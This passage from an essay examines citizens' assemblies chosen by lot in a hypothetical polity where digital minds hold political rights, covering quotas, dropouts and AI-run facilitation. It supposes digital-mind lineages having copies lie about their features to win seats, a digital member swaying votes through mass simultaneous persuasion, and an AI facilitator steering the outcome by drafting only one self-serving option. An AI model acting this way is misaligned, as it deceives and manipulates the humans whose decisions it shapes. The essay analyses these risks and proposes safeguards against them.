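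*Representation, Bicameralism, Political Equality, and Sortition* proposes a different pair of chambers, with Canada's Senate chosen by lot and its House of Commons still elected. In the example polity, this would make it harder for digital minds to pass a law, because they would need influence in both chambers. Money would help them in the elected chamber, while in the other they would need copies in the lottery. But to block a wealth cap, they would need to win over only one chamber.

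Giving each lineage one ticket would keep humans in control of the panel no matter what the digital minds did, but it would treat copies unjustly once they had become different people. Reserving ten seats for digital minds would ensure that the panel always heard from them, which could matter a great deal when it discussed whether owners may delete them. But before any copying, each digital mind would have a 10% chance of a seat on any panel, over 1,000 times a human's chance.

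Quotas also depend on what volunteers say about themselves. Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, explain that under LEXIMIN, volunteers who guess which features are scarce can guarantee themselves a seat by claiming them. They propose a selection rule, Goldilocks, that keeps anyone's chance of selection from being much higher or lower than average. The rule limits what a group of liars can gain, and the limit tightens as the pool grows.

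A human liar usually wants the seat for herself, but a lineage doesn't care which of its copies gets in. It could have 5,000 copies each claim a different combination of features and let the program select the useful ones. Organisers can check a human's age or address against official records, but they would find it much harder to check whether a copy holds the political opinions it reports.

People also drop out. If the panel begins with 50 humans and 50 digital minds, and five humans leave because of illness or childcare, the digital minds have a 50 to 45 majority. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) suggests choosing a panel that allows for dropouts instead of finding replacements later. Here, the organisers might start with a few more humans than the quota requires.

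### Inside the room

One very persuasive member could have far more influence than a single vote. Unlike most voters, assembly members have agreed to listen, and they may vote within days, before the effect of a conversation fades. If a digital member changed the votes of one in 25 of the others, as the chatbots did in the American election experiment, it would win over about four people, enough to turn a 52–48 vote against a wealth cap into a 52–48 vote for it, or the reverse. A human member would need 23 hours to talk to each of the 99 others for 14 minutes. A digital member could hold all the conversations at once, by phone, in 14 minutes.

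Facilitators can already deal with members who talk too much by setting equal speaking times, splitting the panel into small groups and changing the groups each day. They could also ban private messages between members about the topic. These rules would reduce the digital member's advantage in speed while still letting it make the best argument.

An AI system that ran the discussion would have a different kind of power. The best-known experiment is the "Habermas Machine", which researchers at Google DeepMind described in 2024. They tested it on more than 5,000 people in Britain, mostly in groups of five:

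1. Each person wrote down an opinion on a political question.
2. A language model drafted several statements that the group might accept.
3. A second model predicted how each person would rank the drafts, and the system used the predictions to choose the one with the broadest support.
4. The participants criticised that statement, and the system revised it.

Participants preferred the AI mediator's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. The revised statements also took account of criticism from the minority. The comparison with humans is out of date because the models were much weaker than today's. But members of an assembly of humans and digital minds might have reason to suspect the mediator of wanting a particular result, which these participants did not.

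Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, thinks AI could let tens of thousands of people deliberate at once, with translation and plain summaries of technical documents. He warns that summaries tend to understate disagreement and omit unusual views. If 200 of 10,000 comments on a transport plan concern one immigrant neighbourhood, the summary may group them under "community impact" or leave them out. He adds that a few private companies control most of the tools and that no international standard exists for certifying them.

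Summaries are also hard to check. Reber (2025) points out in *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation* that we know much better how to judge a translation than a summary of a political debate. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) introduces a handbook with a chapter on measuring how consistently and reasonably language models weigh arguments compared with human deliberators.

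Landemore's hopes depend on solving this problem. According to the essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, she has speculated that AI could let a large part of the population take turns serving in assemblies. That would answer the complaint that almost nobody gets a seat. In the example polity, a thousand panels of 100 people each year would give every human a place about once a decade. But somebody would have to combine a thousand reports into one law. No human could read them all carefully, so an AI system would probably write the version that the legislature saw.

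A facilitator can also decide the result without misreporting anyone's views, by choosing which options to put to a vote. Suppose all 100 members of a human panel want a $10 million wealth cap but would accept any cap rather than none. If the AI facilitator drafts only a $500 million cap, they would vote for it 100–0, and the result would look like a consensus. Each digital mind would keep $500 million instead of $10 million, and each human's share of the wealth above the cap would be $50,000 instead of $99,000. To prevent this, the panel could let any ten members put their own draft to the vote, and could hire facilitators that the digital minds neither own nor run.
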